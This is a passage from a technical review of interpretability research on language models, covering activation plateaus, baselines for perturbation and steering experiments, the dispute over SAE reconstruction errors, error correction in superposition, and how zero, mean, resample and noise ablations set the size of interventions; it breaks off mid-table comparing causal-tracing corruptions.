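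Sign flips preserve the prompts, activations and method of construction but should destroy the consistent difference between the two sets of prompts. However, the audit found that the resulting vectors can remain aligned with the steering vector. Using more pairs doesn't solve this. If each $d_i$ is a shared part $\mu$ plus an unrelated remainder, averaging with random signs shrinks both by a factor of about $\sqrt n$, so their ratio stays the same. When $\mu$ and the remainders are equally long, the median cosine between $v$ and $\mu$ is about 0.56. If such a control has a large effect, this may be because it still contains much of the direction under test.

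The principal-component baseline has a similar weakness. Two random directions in an eight-dimensional space have a typical cosine of about 0.35, compared with 0.04 in the full space of GPT-2 small. A steering vector that lies mostly in those eight dimensions will therefore overlap substantially with its controls.

### The dispute over SAE reconstruction errors

The choice of baseline mattered most in a dispute over sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE's reconstruction $\hat x$ of an activation $x$ is never exact. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, asked whether the error $\hat x - x$ harms the model more than other errors of the same length. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions, measured the KL divergence over 2 million tokens, and repeated the test with isotropic random points at the same distance from $x$.

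The reconstructions raised the KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer. The gap in prediction loss was similar. This was worrying because researchers train SAEs to minimize the length of the error. If errors of equal length can differ so much in their effect, a shorter error doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful reconstruction.

Gurnee ruled out several explanations:

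- SAEs tend to produce vectors that are too short. But giving the original activation the reconstruction's norm had almost no effect, and correcting the reconstruction's norm made the KL divergence slightly worse.
- Errors at different positions might reinforce each other, while random noise averages out. But when Gurnee replaced only the activation at token 32, the reconstruction still had more than twice the effect of noise at that token, and also at the next one except in the last layer.
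- A few disastrous reconstructions might have raised the average. But the whole distribution had shifted, although the effect did vary a lot. For individual tokens at layer 6, some reconstructions were about as harmful as typical noise and others were far worse than nearly all of 500 random samples.

The gap was smaller for SAEs trained on attention outputs, where the effect was 0.9 to 1.7 times that of noise. These SAEs replace only one layer's contribution, while an SAE on the residual stream replaces the sum of everything the model has computed so far.

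Gurnee's first hypothesis was that isotropic noise is a bad baseline. He imagines a space of 1,000 dimensions in which activations use only 500 and the rest don't affect the model's output. Half of the noise's squared length would then have no effect. Since KL divergence grows with the square of a small displacement, an error of the same length confined to the used dimensions would have twice the effect of the noise. By the same reasoning, ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 would require GPT-2 small to respond to only about 350 to 170 of its 768 dimensions. That seems possible, given how unevenly later layers respond to different directions.

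One commenter suggested that the result might even count in favour of SAEs. If SAE directions are close to the model's real features, errors in their strengths will concentrate on a few features that later layers use, while random noise barely changes any of them. Gurnee replied that this should make nearly every reconstruction worse than noise, which the single-token samples didn't show.

Lee and Heimersheim repeated the experiment with better baselines. The reconstructions again raised the KL divergence more than isotropic noise did, but only about as much as covariance-matched and real mixtures of the same length. At layer 6 the match was close for SAEs with quite different sparsity. At other layers the reconstructions were sometimes better than the mixtures and sometimes worse, and they could not say whether the baseline, the SAEs or the layers caused this variation.

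Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, summarize the outcome by saying that the effect disappears with the better baseline. This slightly overstates the result, because differences between layers remain. Their own results, from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, help explain why isotropic noise was a poor comparison. A linear function of the original activation predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the SAE error, depending on the SAE. It would predict none if the errors were isotropic noise unrelated to the activation. Both the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error raised the loss in proportion to their size.

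This also suggests that SAE errors partly remove content from the base activation, as differences do. A baseline that also partly removed content would probably do more damage than a mixture, so the SAE errors would look milder by comparison.

Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction still changes the output as much as Gurnee measured. With better baselines, however, the evidence no longer supports the stronger claim that SAE errors are unusually harmful for their length.

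Comparing errors at only one length can also mislead. Lee and Heimersheim extended each SAE's error beyond its actual length. For ordinary SAEs, the response curve stayed close to that of covariance-matched mixtures. But for end-to-end SAEs, trained to preserve the model's output and not only the activation, the errors had little effect up to a length of about 50, then a rapidly increasing one. Training had apparently steered these errors into directions to which the model is insensitive at moderate lengths but not at longer ones.

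### Are SAE directions special?

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey tested individual SAE directions in a four-layer transformer, using an SAE trained on the residual stream after the third layer. For each feature, Lindsey took inputs on which it was active, either removed or doubled it, and measured the increase in loss. If the feature has strength $f$ and direction $d$, removing it displaces the activation by $-fd$ and doubling it by $+fd$. Other perturbations of the same length served as controls.

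Lindsey concluded that models respond to SAE directions more than would be expected by chance, but warned that the results were preliminary. Lindsey also noted that isotropic perturbations are arguably a weak baseline, since SAE directions probably concentrate in the dimensions that matter most, and added a stronger one. Removing a feature did much more damage than doubling it, and according to Giglemiani and colleagues' summary, weakening a feature was almost as harmful as removing it.

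Lee and Heimersheim connect this asymmetry with their own finding that subtracting the base activation has a large effect. In both cases, removing existing content disrupts the model more than adding a vector of the same length. Geometry can also contribute. Suppose a feature and the rest of the activation are at right angles and equally long. Removing the feature turns the activation by 45 degrees, while doubling it turns the activation by 18 degrees. If the feature is a fifth as long as the rest, the angles are 11.3 and 10.5 degrees, so geometry explains little of the asymmetry for weak features.

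To avoid confusing the effect of adding a direction with that of removing one, Lee and Heimersheim added SAE directions that were not active in the text. Directions from every SAE type they tested changed the output more than isotropic directions did. Some SAEs' directions also changed it more than covariance-matched mixtures did, while others changed it less. Directions from sparser SAEs, which use fewer directions per activation, had larger effects.

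In the forum version, Lee and Heimersheim suggest that the effect of sparsity may arise because sparser SAEs' directions align more with the main principal components, and not necessarily because sparser SAEs find better features. End-to-end SAEs had the weakest directions when trained purely on the output, even though they are meant to preserve it. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that these directions are more isotropic, which would make them weak for the same reason that isotropic noise is weak. They also caution that the comparison may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance with the same number of active directions.

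*Finding Features in Transformers* compared SAE directions with real mixtures in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B by rotating early activations at constant norm. In most cases the SAE directions behaved much like the real mixtures, whether the features were active on the input or picked at random from the dictionary. Contrastive directions had an effect at much smaller angles. These were computed like steering vectors, from two sets of matched prompts that contrasted English with Mandarin, Python with Haskell, or male with female.

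The contrastive directions had an advantage, however, because the experiment rotated English activations along the direction from English to Mandarin. That rotation removes what English activations share and adds what Mandarin activations share. The real mixtures and unrelated SAE directions don't remove anything so specific to the input. This is a milder form of the problem that Lee and Heimersheim found with differences.

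Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim largely avoid this by applying contrastive directions to generic web text. In Gemma-2-9B, directions for wealth and gender had a larger effect than random ones at every angle for at least 63 per cent of prompts. But the random directions were isotropic, so part of the gap may reflect covariance. Together, the two studies make it likely that models are more sensitive to contrastive directions than to comparable random ones, though by how much is uncertain.

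Other evidence is also a reason not to assume that SAE directions are special. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) built baseline SAEs with either the feature directions or the activation patterns restricted to random values, and these matched fully trained SAEs in interpretability. On synthetic data with known features, trained SAEs explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 9 per cent of the features. Both results show that an SAE can do well on standard measures without finding the right directions, though neither measures how sensitive a model is to a direction. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that Gemma-2-9B was more sensitive to its most active SAE directions than to blends of them, so an ordinary response to a direction doesn't prove that the direction is arbitrary.

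### The gradient study

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, measured sensitivity without moving the activation at all. At many points in GPT-2, they computed the gradient of the prediction loss $L$ and took its component along a direction $\hat d$ of length one:

$$\bigl|\nabla L(x)\cdot\hat d\,\bigr|.$$

From layer 3 onwards, the rate at which the loss starts to change as the activation moves along $\hat d$ was significantly larger for differences between two real activations than for either isotropic or covariance-matched random directions.

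Olmo and colleagues present this as support for earlier work on finite displacements by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Giglemiani and colleagues, but that work used differences from the base activation. Lee and Heimersheim's mixtures are a more relevant comparison, because both studies subtracted one arbitrary activation from another. Their results conflict. Lee and Heimersheim found almost no advantage for real mixtures over covariance-matched ones, while Olmo and colleagues found a clear one.

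The two studies measured different things. The gradient of the loss describes only the first small step, while Lee and Heimersheim looked at displacements up to a length of 101 and used KL divergence. KL divergence includes every change in the output, whereas the loss depends only on the probability of the correct next token.

But this may not be enough to resolve the conflict. For a fixed gradient, the average squared slope along $a_1 - a_2$, before scaling to length one, is

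$$\mathbb E\bigl[(\nabla L\cdot(a_1-a_2))^2\bigr] = 2\,\nabla L^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma\,\nabla L,$$

and it is exactly the same for $r_1 - r_2$. If the activations are independent of the gradient, a real advantage can arise only from scaling the directions to length one, from averaging absolute values instead of squares, or from a difference in how the random vectors were constructed.

Extreme activations could plausibly explain why random directions have smaller slopes than real differences. If the covariance includes first tokens with massive activations, most random vectors, unlike most real differences, point along a few extreme coordinates. If the loss at ordinary tokens hardly depends on those coordinates, the random directions will have small slopes. That could also explain why the gap starts at layer 3, since massive activations typically appear after the first few layers. Alternatively,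 the real activations may have come from the same text as the base activation, so that their differences involved content relevant to the current prediction. Repeating the measurement with activations from other texts, and without first tokens, would test both ideas.

In the same study, Olmo and colleagues added isotropic noise to the outputs of MLP layers, with lengths that varied about 14-fold within each test. The noise's length generally correlated only weakly with the change in loss, and the effect of a perturbation could vary by as much as three orders of magnitude depending on its direction. The gradient predicted the change better than length did, particularly in later layers and for small perturbations.

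They then used gradients to decide which directions an SAE should use for each activation. When they added the resulting directions to activations at layer 7, the probability of the tokens associated with each direction rose on average more than five times as much as with an ordinary SAE of the same sparsity. The two SAEs' most effective directions were about equally strong, and the gradient-based SAE did better mainly because fewer of its directions had no effect on their associated tokens.

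## What produces plateaus, and whether they protect particular directions

When choosing the size of an intervention, it helps to know where the plateau ends and why it ends sooner in some directions than in others. Both depend on what produces plateaus. The mechanism is now fairly clear and lies mostly in the MLPs. One theory is that plateaus exist to protect the model's features from noise, but the evidence for this is weaker.

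### The role of the MLPs

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, studied GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". In small steps, they moved the last-position activation from its value in one prompt to its value in the other. They rotated the direction and changed the length evenly, because a straight line between two activations can pass through unusually short vectors. At each step they recorded the activation $x$ at a later layer and computed

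$$D = \frac{\lVert x-A\rVert}{\lVert x-A\rVert+\lVert x-B\rVert},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the activations at that layer in the two unmodified runs. $D$ is 0 when the later layer behaves as it does for the first prompt and 1 when it behaves as it does for the second.

For some pairs, $D$ rose almost steadily, while for others it stayed near 0, jumped, and then stayed near 1. The jump became sharper with each layer Shinkle and Heimersheim added between the intervention and the measurement, whether they measured later or intervened earlier. When the number of layers in between was fixed, early layers sharpened the curve more than late ones, but late layers sharpened it too. This fits Heimersheim's earlier observation that real and random starting points behaved alike when he perturbed the twelfth layer of GPT-2 small, where almost no layers remain to produce a plateau.

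To separate the effects of attention and the MLPs, they froze the outputs of one or the other, replacing each frozen layer's output at every step along the path with its average over all steps. Freezing attention hardly changed the curves, but the plateaus disappeared when they froze the MLPs.

Attention could have produced plateaus because its weights level off near 0 and 1, as Shinkle points out in a reply to a reader. The freezing experiment shows that this made little difference here. However, the intervention was at the last token, which no other position can attend to, so it left all the other positions unchanged. Attention might contribute more when the intervention is at an earlier token, because that also changes what later positions read from that token.

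Plateaus don't require LayerNorm. Shinkle and Heimersheim got almost the same curves from a version of GPT-2 Large that Baroni and colleagues had fine-tuned to use a linear operation in place of LayerNorm. LayerNorm was a plausible cause because the norm of the residual stream dips around the jump, and dividing by a smaller norm magnifies each step. However, the fine-tuned model started from weights trained with LayerNorm, and its MLPs may have taken over part of LayerNorm's role.

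Finally, they computed the Jacobian, or matrix of derivatives, of each MLP. Its overall size spiked at the steps where the output jumped. More MLP units also switched on or off per unit of distance there than inside the stable regions, where Janiak and colleagues had found that many units switch without a jump in the output. The pair without a plateau showed no such increase in switching. The overall size of a Jacobian is a crude measure because it includes sensitivity to directions in which the activation isn't moving. The evidence also comes from one model and mostly from example pairs.

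### How modest slopes multiply into a step

None of these MLPs has to contain a sharp threshold. Let $u$ be an activation's position on the path from the first prompt (0) to the second (1), and let $f_l$ be the function that turns its position before layer $l$ into its position after it. By the chain rule, the slope of the whole network is the product of the slopes of the layers:

$$\frac{dF}{du} = f_1'(u_0)\, f_2'(u_1) \cdots f_n'(u_{n-1}),$$

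where $u_l$ is the position after layer $l$. The residual path alone gives each layer a slope of 1. If the MLP adds a little to this near the middle of the path and subtracts a little near the ends, the product grows in the middle and shrinks at the ends.

As an illustration, suppose every layer applies

$$f(u) = u - 0.2\,u(1-u)(1-2u).$$

Its slope is 1.1 at the midpoint and 0.8 at the ends. The curve stays within 0.02 of a straight line, so one layer's effect would be hard to see on a plot. The table shows the effect of repeating the layer.

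| Layers crossed | Slope at the midpoint | Slope at the ends | Final position, starting at 20% | Starting at 40% | Starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.33 | 11% | 34% | 66% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.11 | 5% | 26% | 74% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 0.01 | 0.6% | 9% | 91% |
| 30 | 17 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 99% |

After 30 layers, an activation that started 40 per cent of the way to the second prompt has almost the same effect as the first prompt. This requires the layers' steep parts to be at roughly the same point. Early layers help by moving activations away from the midpoint before later layers receive them. This movement also explains why the spikes in the Jacobian were narrower in deeper layers, where few of the evenly spaced steps were still near the boundary.

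If this picture is right, an intervention at an early layer has a sharper threshold than one of the same relative size at a late layer. A small displacement could then have no effect at an early layer and a small, roughly proportional effect at a late one, even if the model uses the direction in both places. Experimenters sometimes hold later layers fixed to isolate a component's direct effect on the output. If they fix the MLPs in those layers, the plateau should disappear, so a threshold measured in the ordinary model wouldn't apply.

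### Interference and error correction

The mechanism leaves open why training would produce such curves. Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus in the first place because of a theory about the interference that superposition causes: reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. This interference has a minimum size. Suppose $F$ features share $d$ dimensions, and each linear readout gives 1 when only its own feature is present at strength 1. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give the lower bound on the mean squared interference between two features:

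$$W = \frac{F-d}{d(F-1)}.$$

With 768 dimensions and 10,000 features, $W$ is 0.0012, so an active feature typically shifts the readout of any other up or down by about 0.035. Giglemiani and colleagues found about 21 SAE directions in a typical GPT-2 activation. If 21 features are active and their contributions have unrelated signs, the total error is about 0.16. In 40 matrices from released models, mostly SAE dictionaries, Borobia and colleagues found that even the best linear readout had 0.6 to 20 per cent more squared interference than the lower bound.

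A single error of 0.16 does little harm, because a threshold at one half still distinguishes a present feature from an absent one. Errors become a problem when later layers compute with the noisy values. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that compute logical functions of yes-or-no features. A neuron that outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1+f_2-1)$, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, computes whether both features are present. The obvious design uses one such neuron for every pair of features.

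Hänni and colleagues prove that far fewer neurons are enough if few features are active at a time. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and responds if at least two of them are present. Averaging all the neurons connected to both $f_1$ and $f_2$ gives approximately the right answer for that pair. Other active features add errors to this average, and in a deep network built this way the errors can grow exponentially. For example, an error of 0.02 that tripled at each layer would exceed the strength of a feature after four layers.

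Other theorists ran into the same problem. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) say that an earlier technique was limited to a single layer because errors accumulated, and they propose a method that eliminates those errors. *Circuits in Superposition 2* replaces an earlier construction whose errors also grew too large over several layers.

Hänni and colleagues put a correction layer after each computing layer. It works in three steps:

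1. It reads every feature from the noisy activation.
2. For each feature that is present, it writes +1 or −1 into a random set of neurons assigned to that feature.
3. It rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

If the interference in a neuron is below one third, rounding removes it. Some errors remain because active features can share neurons, but these stay small if few features are active. If the interference is too large, the neuron rounds to the wrong number. Rounding therefore produces both the flat part of a plateau, where displacements disappear, and the edge beyond which they persist. The construction handles up to roughly $d^{1.5}$ features in a network $d$ neurons wide, ignoring logarithmic factors.

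Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus in GPT-2 only "weak evidence" for error correction. They prove that networks with correction layers can compute in superposition at great depth, but not that every network that computes in superposition must correct errors, let alone by rounding.

More specifically, the theory implies that useful error correction has to be selective, because a network that suppressed every small displacement would also suppress changes in its own features. Experimenters can test whether a network removes a displacement that spreads a little over many features but lets through an equally long one that changes a single feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this behavior feature-specific error correction.

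### Single directions against mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether models respond more to candidate feature directions than to mixtures of them. They took two directions, made them orthogonal to the base activation and to each other, and rotated the activation towards

$$\hat d(\varphi) = \cos\varphi\;\hat d_1 + \sin\varphi\;\hat d_2.$$

At $\varphi = 0°$ this is the first direction, at 90° the second, and at 45° an even mixture. For each $\varphi$, they measured the plateau-breaking angle $\alpha(\varphi)$ using rotations that kept the norm constant.

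They then assumed that the response to a displacement $v$ depends on a weighted sum of powers, $\sum_i w_i\,|\hat f_i\cdot v|^p$, where the $\hat f_i$ are the directions to which the model is sensitive. A rotation by $\alpha$ displaces the activation by $\sin\alpha\,\lVert x\rVert$ along $\hat d(\varphi)$. The rest of the displacement points back along $x$ and drops out of the sum. As fractions of $\lVert x\rVert$, the displacement's components along the two chosen directions are $a = \sin\alpha\cos\varphi$ and $b = \sin\alpha\sin\varphi$. If no other directions matter, the plateau breaks when

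$$\left(\frac{a}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{b}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1,$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the plateau-breaking angles of the two directions on their own. This is the equation of a superellipse. It is an ordinary ellipse for $p = 2$ and bulges towards a rectangle as $p$ increases. The exponent measures how much the model favours the two directions over their mixtures.

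To see how much, suppose both directions break the plateau at the same angle $\alpha_0$. For an even mixture, $a = b = \sin\alpha/\sqrt2$, so the equation becomes

$$2\left(\frac{\sin\alpha}{\sqrt2\,\sin\alpha_0}\right)^p = 1, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \frac{\sin\alpha}{\sin\alpha_0} = 2^{1/2-1/p}.$$

At $p = 2$ the ratio is 1, and the mixture breaks the plateau at the same distance as the pure directions. At $p = 2.4$ the ratio is 1.06, so the mixture must go about 6 per cent further. If each direction alone needs a rotation of 30 degrees, the mixture needs 32. As $p$ goes to infinity, the directions' thresholds become independent and the ratio approaches $\sqrt2$.

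Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that a network computing in superposition needs an exponent above 2. With $p = 2$ the response is a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent axes as the space has dimensions, so it can't favour a larger number of feature directions over everything else.

They fitted the exponent for six types of direction at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B. The contrastive directions came from 14 two-sided concepts such as gender and tense, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. Of the 528 pairs these form, they kept the 318 with a cosine below 0.1, since making two overlapping directions orthogonal would change what they represent. The SAE directions were the 33 most active ones on web text. MELBO, a method by Mack and Turner, searches for directions that change later activations as much as possible and needs no labelled prompts. The other three types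 were baselines. The table's last column applies the formula above to the mean exponent.

| Direction type | Mean exponent | 95% interval | Median | Extra distance for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE, most active | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
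| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The contrastive directions clearly differ from the baselines. The SAE directions differ only narrowly, since their interval starts at 2.14 and the principal components' interval ends at 2.12. The MELBO interval overlaps all three baseline intervals, so the evidence that MELBO directions differ from the baselines is weak, even though their mean is above 2.

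For contrastive directions, the result held in five more models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Aya families. It also held when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim added the displacement instead of rotating, intervened at layers 5, 10 or 20, or measured KL divergence instead of L2 distance. Throughout, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. When they gradually rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

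However, a purely quadratic response can also give an exponent above 2 for a particular pair. If the two directions' effects on later layers partly cancel, a mixture has a weaker effect than either direction alone. A cosine of −0.11 between the two effects is enough to make an even mixture go 6 per cent further. If the effects reinforce each other, the exponent falls below 2. Over many pairs with arbitrary signs, the two cases should roughly balance, and the baseline medians are all within 0.03 of 2. But the prompt sets fix the sign of each contrastive direction, and the sweep from 0 to 90 degrees covers only mixtures with positive amounts of both. Reversing one direction of each pair and measuring again would show whether cancellation contributes to the result.

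A high exponent doesn't show that a direction is a feature either. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximize the exponent and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

The effect is also small compared with the differences between directions, which are as large as 70-fold and ruled out a single cutoff. The exponent doesn't capture these differences because the formula divides each direction by its own plateau-breaking angle. The right size for an intervention therefore depends much more on its direction than on whether that direction is pure or an even mixture of two.

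### A network with known features

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the measurement on a small network whose features are known. The setup comes from Vaintrob's *A tale of three theories* (2026). The input is a long list of features, with two on at strength 1 and the rest off, plus random noise. The network has to recover the clean list after passing the input through a hidden layer with fewer neurons than there are features. Vaintrob trained such networks, whereas Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fixed random connections and tuned only a few settings, such as the scale of the input and output.

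With 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features, the true feature directions gave exponents between 3 and 3.4, rising with the number of features per neuron. Tilting the directions until their cosine with the true features was about 0.8 lowered the exponent to between 2.3 and 2.6. The values near 2.3 in language models could therefore come from directions that only approximate the true features, and the true ones might have a higher exponent.

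The toy network is a favourable test, however, because its activation function, $\tanh^3$, is almost flat around zero. Dividing a displacement between two groups of neurons keeps both closer to the flat part, so we should expect exponents above 2. In one network with 8,192 features, the plateau ended at displacements of 4.1 to 4.3 along the single directions and at 4.70 along their even mixture. A real feature has a strength of only 1, so these displacements are far larger than anything the network is meant to process. They are this large because the cutoff was half of the maximum response, which the network approaches only at extreme inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the specific values.

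In the same network, the rule for two directions doesn't extend to many. If the power law held for all features at once, an even mixture of $n$ of them would need $n^{1/2-1/p}$ times the displacement of a single feature. With the fitted exponent of 2.91, an isotropic random direction would need a displacement of about 15. It needed 5.93, about 1.4 times as much as a single feature. A patch from another text changes many features together, so an exponent measured on pairs can't predict the size at which such a patch takes effect.

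### Rival explanations

Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote Hänni and colleagues' paper, objected in a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's report that superposition isn't needed to explain the early results. He argued that they follow if the model behaves correctly on ordinary text and reads information from particular directions. For example, a model that answers a multiple-choice question after seeing five worked examples should give the same answer after a different five, even though its activations differ slightly. A good model must therefore tolerate small variations around real activations, but nothing in training makes it stable around activations it never produces. A random displacement hardly changes any one readout because it is nearly orthogonal to all the readout directions, while a displacement along one of those directions changes that readout a lot.

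Heimersheim agreed that the results can't show whether models use superposition; he had assumed that they do and was asking about error correction. But he replied that correct behaviour still needs explaining, and that Chan hadn't explained how the model becomes insensitive. He ruled out the final normalization and the softmax because the effect vanished when he perturbed the twelfth layer. He concluded that later layers must somehow shrink the disturbance, and suggested that thresholds in the MLP units might do this. Shinkle and Heimersheim's later experiments support that part of his answer. They don't settle whether the insensitivity serves to correct errors, because MLPs could produce the same curves whether or not there is interference to remove. The second half of the early evidence, the apparent sensitivity to real-activation directions, has also weakened, since Lee and Heimersheim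 found that much of it depended on the baseline.

The exponent experiment only partly addresses Chan's objection. It shows that models respond differently to some directions than to mixtures of them, which a general tolerance of small changes wouldn't explain. But a network without superposition would also produce an exponent above 2 if it had one orthogonal direction per feature and a separate threshold for each. Showing superposition would require finding more favoured directions than dimensions, and the experiment used 33 contrastive directions in a model with 3,584 dimensions.

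Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss two other explanations. One is that plateaus might reflect robustness that the model learns for general reasons, so that broad regions of activation space lead to the same output. This fits the finding by Janiak and colleagues that plateaus sharpen during training. But a model would have to learn error correction too, so that finding doesn't distinguish general robustness from error correction. General robustness also doesn't obviously explain why exponents are above 2 in candidate feature directions but near 2 in the baselines.

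The other possibility is that real activations lie on a thin, curved manifold, and that later layers move slightly displaced activations back onto it. This could also explain the exponents. A contrastive direction leads from one kind of real activation to another, while a mixture of two may lead to activations that no text produces, so later layers would counteract it more. If so, the exponent should be lower for concepts that often occur together than for concepts that rarely do, such as two programming languages. Wealth and gender often occur together in text, yet that pair gave an exponent of 2.40, close to the average for all contrastive pairs. One pair is weak evidence, but the comparison would be easy to extend.

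The synthetic activations that Giglemiani and colleagues built from SAE directions had weaker plateaus than real activations. This is a problem for the simplest form of error correction. If a model corrected each feature separately, any sum of a realistic number of features should have a plateau, whether or not those features normally occur together. The result might mean that plateaus depend on which features occur together, as the manifold explanation implies. Or it might only mean that SAE directions aren't the features the model uses.

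## Noise, zero, mean and donor values in patching and ablation

When experimenters replace an activation, the new value determines how far the activation moves. Two standard ways of removing the same component can therefore change the activation by very different amounts.

### How each replacement sets the size

Let $x$ be the output of a component such as an attention head, $\mu$ its mean over a dataset, and $V$ the average squared distance between $x$ and $\mu$. If an experimenter replaces $x$ with a constant $c$, the average squared length of the displacement is

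$$\mathbb E\,\lVert c-x\rVert^2 = \lVert c-\mu\rVert^2 + V.$$

Replacing an activation with its mean $\mu$ gives the smallest average squared perturbation of any constant. Replacing it with zero increases that average by $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a constant $c^*$ that minimizes the damage to the output, and it usually lies some distance from the mean.

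Replacing $x$ with a value $x'$ from an unrelated prompt gives a displacement with an average squared length of $2V$, because $x$ and $x'$ both vary. If the donor prompt shares most of its tokens with the original, the two activations are correlated and the displacement is shorter. Its average squared length is then $2(1-\rho)V$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two activations' deviations from the mean.

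The table applies these formulas to an invented head. Its mean output has length 8, its output typically differs from the mean by a vector of length 3, and it writes into a residual stream of length 50. The optimized constant is 2 away from the mean, and the correlation with the matched donor is 0.75.

| Replacement | Displacement | Average squared length | Typical length | Relative to the stream |
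|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $-x$ | $\lVert\mu\rVert^2+V$ | 8.5 | 17% |
| Mean | $\mu-x$ | $V$ | 3.0 | 6% |
| Optimized constant | $c^*-x$ | $\lVert c^*-\mu\rVert^2+V$ | 3.6 | 7% |
| Unrelated prompt | $x'-x$ | $2V$ | 4.2 | 8% |
| Matched donor | $x_{\text{donor}}-x$ | $2(1-\rho)V$ | 2.1 | 4% |

Papers don't use the names of these methods consistently. Li and Janson use "resample ablation" to mean replacing an activation with one from an independently drawn prompt, while Heimersheim and Nanda use it to mean replacing an activation with one from a matched corrupted prompt. In the example, the displacement is twice as long with the independent prompt as with the matched one.

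Noising and denoising patches to a single component move its activation the same distance in opposite directions. If their effects differ, the cause must be something other than the size of the change, such as its direction or the state of the rest of the network.

### Causal tracing and the size of its noise

Gaussian noise is the one common corruption whose size experimenters set directly. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it in causal tracing, a form of activation patching for finding where a model recalls a fact. They corrupted prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" by adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). They restored one clean activation at a time in GPT-2 XL and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

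The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent over 1,000 facts, with ten noise samples each. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, around layer 15, raised the probability to 15.0 per cent. Restoring the outputs of about ten neighbouring MLP layers at that token had a similar effect, while restoring attention outputs there had much less effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

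Meng and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of $3\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the token embeddings. If an embedding's coordinates average about zero, this noise is about three times as long as the embedding. The next table is based on that assumption and leaves out position embeddings. Its last column gives the effects they reported for different kinds of noise.

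| Noise on each coordinate | Relative size | Angle it turns the embedding | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, $\sigma$ | 1.0 | 45° | very small |
| Uniform, $-3\sigma$ to $3\sigma$ | 1.7 | 60° | large enough for tracing, but smaller than with $3\sigma$ |
| Gaussian, $3\sigma$ | 3.0 | 72° | 27.0% to 8.5% |

Meng and colleagues needed large noise because a small drop in probability leaves little for a restored activation to recover. They therefore chose the factor of three for its effect on the output, and nothing suggests that embeddings naturally vary that much.

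They also found that noise with the mean and covariance of real token embeddings was strong enough for tracing. If they added it in the same way, its variance was no greater than that of the isotropic noise that had almost no effect. Its stronger effect would then have to come from its direction or mean, which fits the evidence that isotropic directions have weak effects.

The absolute noise level doesn't carry over between models. Meng and colleagues matched the noise to the size of the embeddings, using a standard deviation of 0.025 for GPT-J and 0.03 for GPT-NeoX. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) applies the same three-standard-deviation rule to Llama, Mistral and Pythia models and gives a value of about 0.3, ten times the GPT-NeoX figure.

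### Noise against token replacement

Zhang and Nanda asked whether causal tracing would find the same locations if the prompt were corrupted with a different word instead of noise. Their alternative, symmetric token replacement, swaps the key tokens for related ones of the same length, as in the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts. They compared the two methods on five tasks. For the tasks involving attention heads, they counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean.

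| Task and model | With noise | With token replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, GPT-2 XL | Clear MLP peak near layer 16 | Weak peak, 2 to 5 times lower |
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0 of 3 name-mover heads, 2 of 4 S-inhibition heads | 1 of 3 and 3 of 4 |
| Later years, GPT-2 small | 7 heads | 3 heads, 2 of them also found with noise |
| Python documentation, 4-layer model | 7 heads at the last token | 4 heads, 3 of them also found with noise |
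| Addition and subtraction, GPT-J | Flatter MLP effects | Up to 4 times more concentrated |

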